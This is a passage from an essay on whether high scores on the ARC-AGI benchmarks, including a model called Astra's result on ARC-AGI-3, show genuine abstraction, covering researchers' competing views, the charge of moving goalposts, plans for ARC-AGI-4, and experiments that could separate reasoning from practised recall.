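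Mike Knoop took a similar position in ARC Prize's review of the year in December 2025. He ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but wrote that AGI still required new ideas. In spring 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence". It said that models that answer without extended reasoning can only memorise patterns and retrieve blends of them.

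In September the foundation went further, writing that ARC-AGI-3 required AI to build causal models of unfamiliar worlds and reach goals without specific instructions, and that Astra "clears this bar". It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Since a causal model of a new game is a general rule formed from particular observations, the foundation has in effect accepted that Astra can abstract, at least within the games.

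Melanie Mitchell's group applies a stricter standard by asking whether models abstract as people do. The unintended rules in its ConceptARC study and the inconsistent answers in *PotARCin* are good reasons not to infer abstraction from a score alone, but they do not show that models lack it.

Pfister and Jud take the most negative view, attributing o3's score to knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence. They wrote in January 2025, so their conclusion covers only the first version of the test.

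At the other extreme, *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) calls o3 "at least, a form of AGI" in a passage added after o3's result. It cites o3's ARC score and its results in mathematics and programming, but accepts that o3 makes strange mistakes. Calling o3 a form of AGI is a claim about the breadth of its abilities, which a score on ARC-AGI-1 does little to support.

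Case and Danger also use the term "fluid intelligence" generously, crediting their search program AlexNot with some despite its modest score on ARC-AGI-2. If such a program has a little fluid intelligence, it is hard to deny that a language model that solves over 90% of the semi-private tasks has some too.

Much of this disagreement is about how much a solver may know beforehand. Pfister and Jud discount success that depends on learned operations, whereas Chollet allows some prior knowledge and tries to hold it constant. Someone who cares only about what a model can do with a new puzzle has no reason to discount success that depends on learned operations.

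### The goalposts and ARC-AGI-4

A common complaint about AI research is that people change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. According to Pfister and Jud, researchers proposed chess, Go, image recognition and translation as tasks that required intelligence, but each time a machine succeeded, people decided that its methods were not intelligent. ARC can look like another example, because its makers have announced or released a harder version after each success, each time saying that AGI is still some way off.

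The makers reply that they always meant the series to track the remaining gap between people and machines, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". When the team previewed the games in 2025, The Decoder quoted it as writing, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The foundation says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving the test would not prove AGI, and Chollet had said the same about ARC-AGI-1.

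This is a good answer to the charge that they changed their standard after losing. But in 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few examples, and the foundation makes no such claim for Astra. Chollet may have overestimated what the test measured, or models may have passed it with far more relevant training than he had in mind.

In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. How long each version of ARC lasts is a rough indication of how close that is. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. A commercial model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after less than 16 months, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 after just over five months.

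The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", according to Faisal. Solvers could pass the earlier versions by applying known ideas. ARC Prize wrote in September that it was also exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

It may be hard to keep such a test easy for people. Few people ever have an idea that is new to the world, and if ordinary testers can't solve a task, a model's failure doesn't reveal a gap between people and models. If the idea only has to be new to the solver, as when a toddler discovers that a stick can reach a toy, the games of ARC-AGI-3 already require something similar. Scoring is also difficult because an invention can be good in many ways, while a grid has one correct answer and a game has a definite end.

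A poor result on ARC-AGI-4 would also be weak evidence about abstraction, because a person can be very good at seeing that a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case without ever inventing a concept.

### Can behaviour settle the question?

If abstraction is just the ability to apply a rule to new cases that look different, behaviour can show it. We already judge people this way when they solve a puzzle but cannot explain how. Researchers would need enough varied cases to rule out the likely shortcuts, which *PotARCin* and the larger sets of ConceptARC tasks are meant to provide.

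But abstraction also includes forming the rule from particular cases. Two models could give identical answers to every ARC task even if one works out each rule from the demonstrations and the other recognises it from practice. Researchers would need evidence other than the scores to tell them apart.

The most useful evidence would probably come from the training data. The company that trained a model could rank the hidden tasks by how closely they resemble that data, then compare the model's scores on the most and least similar tasks. If the model did almost as well on the least similar ones, practice would be a poor explanation for its success. Only the company could do this, and it would need ARC Prize's permission to see the hidden tasks.

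Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. To carry out the experiment that Mondorf and colleagues propose, a researcher could give Qwen3.5-27B a task about moving shapes and replace part of its internal activity with activity recorded during a task about recolouring them. If Qwen then recoloured the shapes, the inserted activity would be helping to produce the answer. This would not show whether Qwen had formed the concept of recolouring during the task or learned it in training, unless the operation was absent from its training data.

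This kind of experiment requires access to a model's weights, which OpenAI has not released for Astra. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. But the Standard harness allows a cruder experiment, because Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes, and the tester controls the text it receives. A tester could reverse one of the rules in those notes, such as which way a control turns an object, and watch the next few moves. If Astra followed the altered rule until the screen showed it was wrong, it must have been using the rule in its notes to choose its moves.
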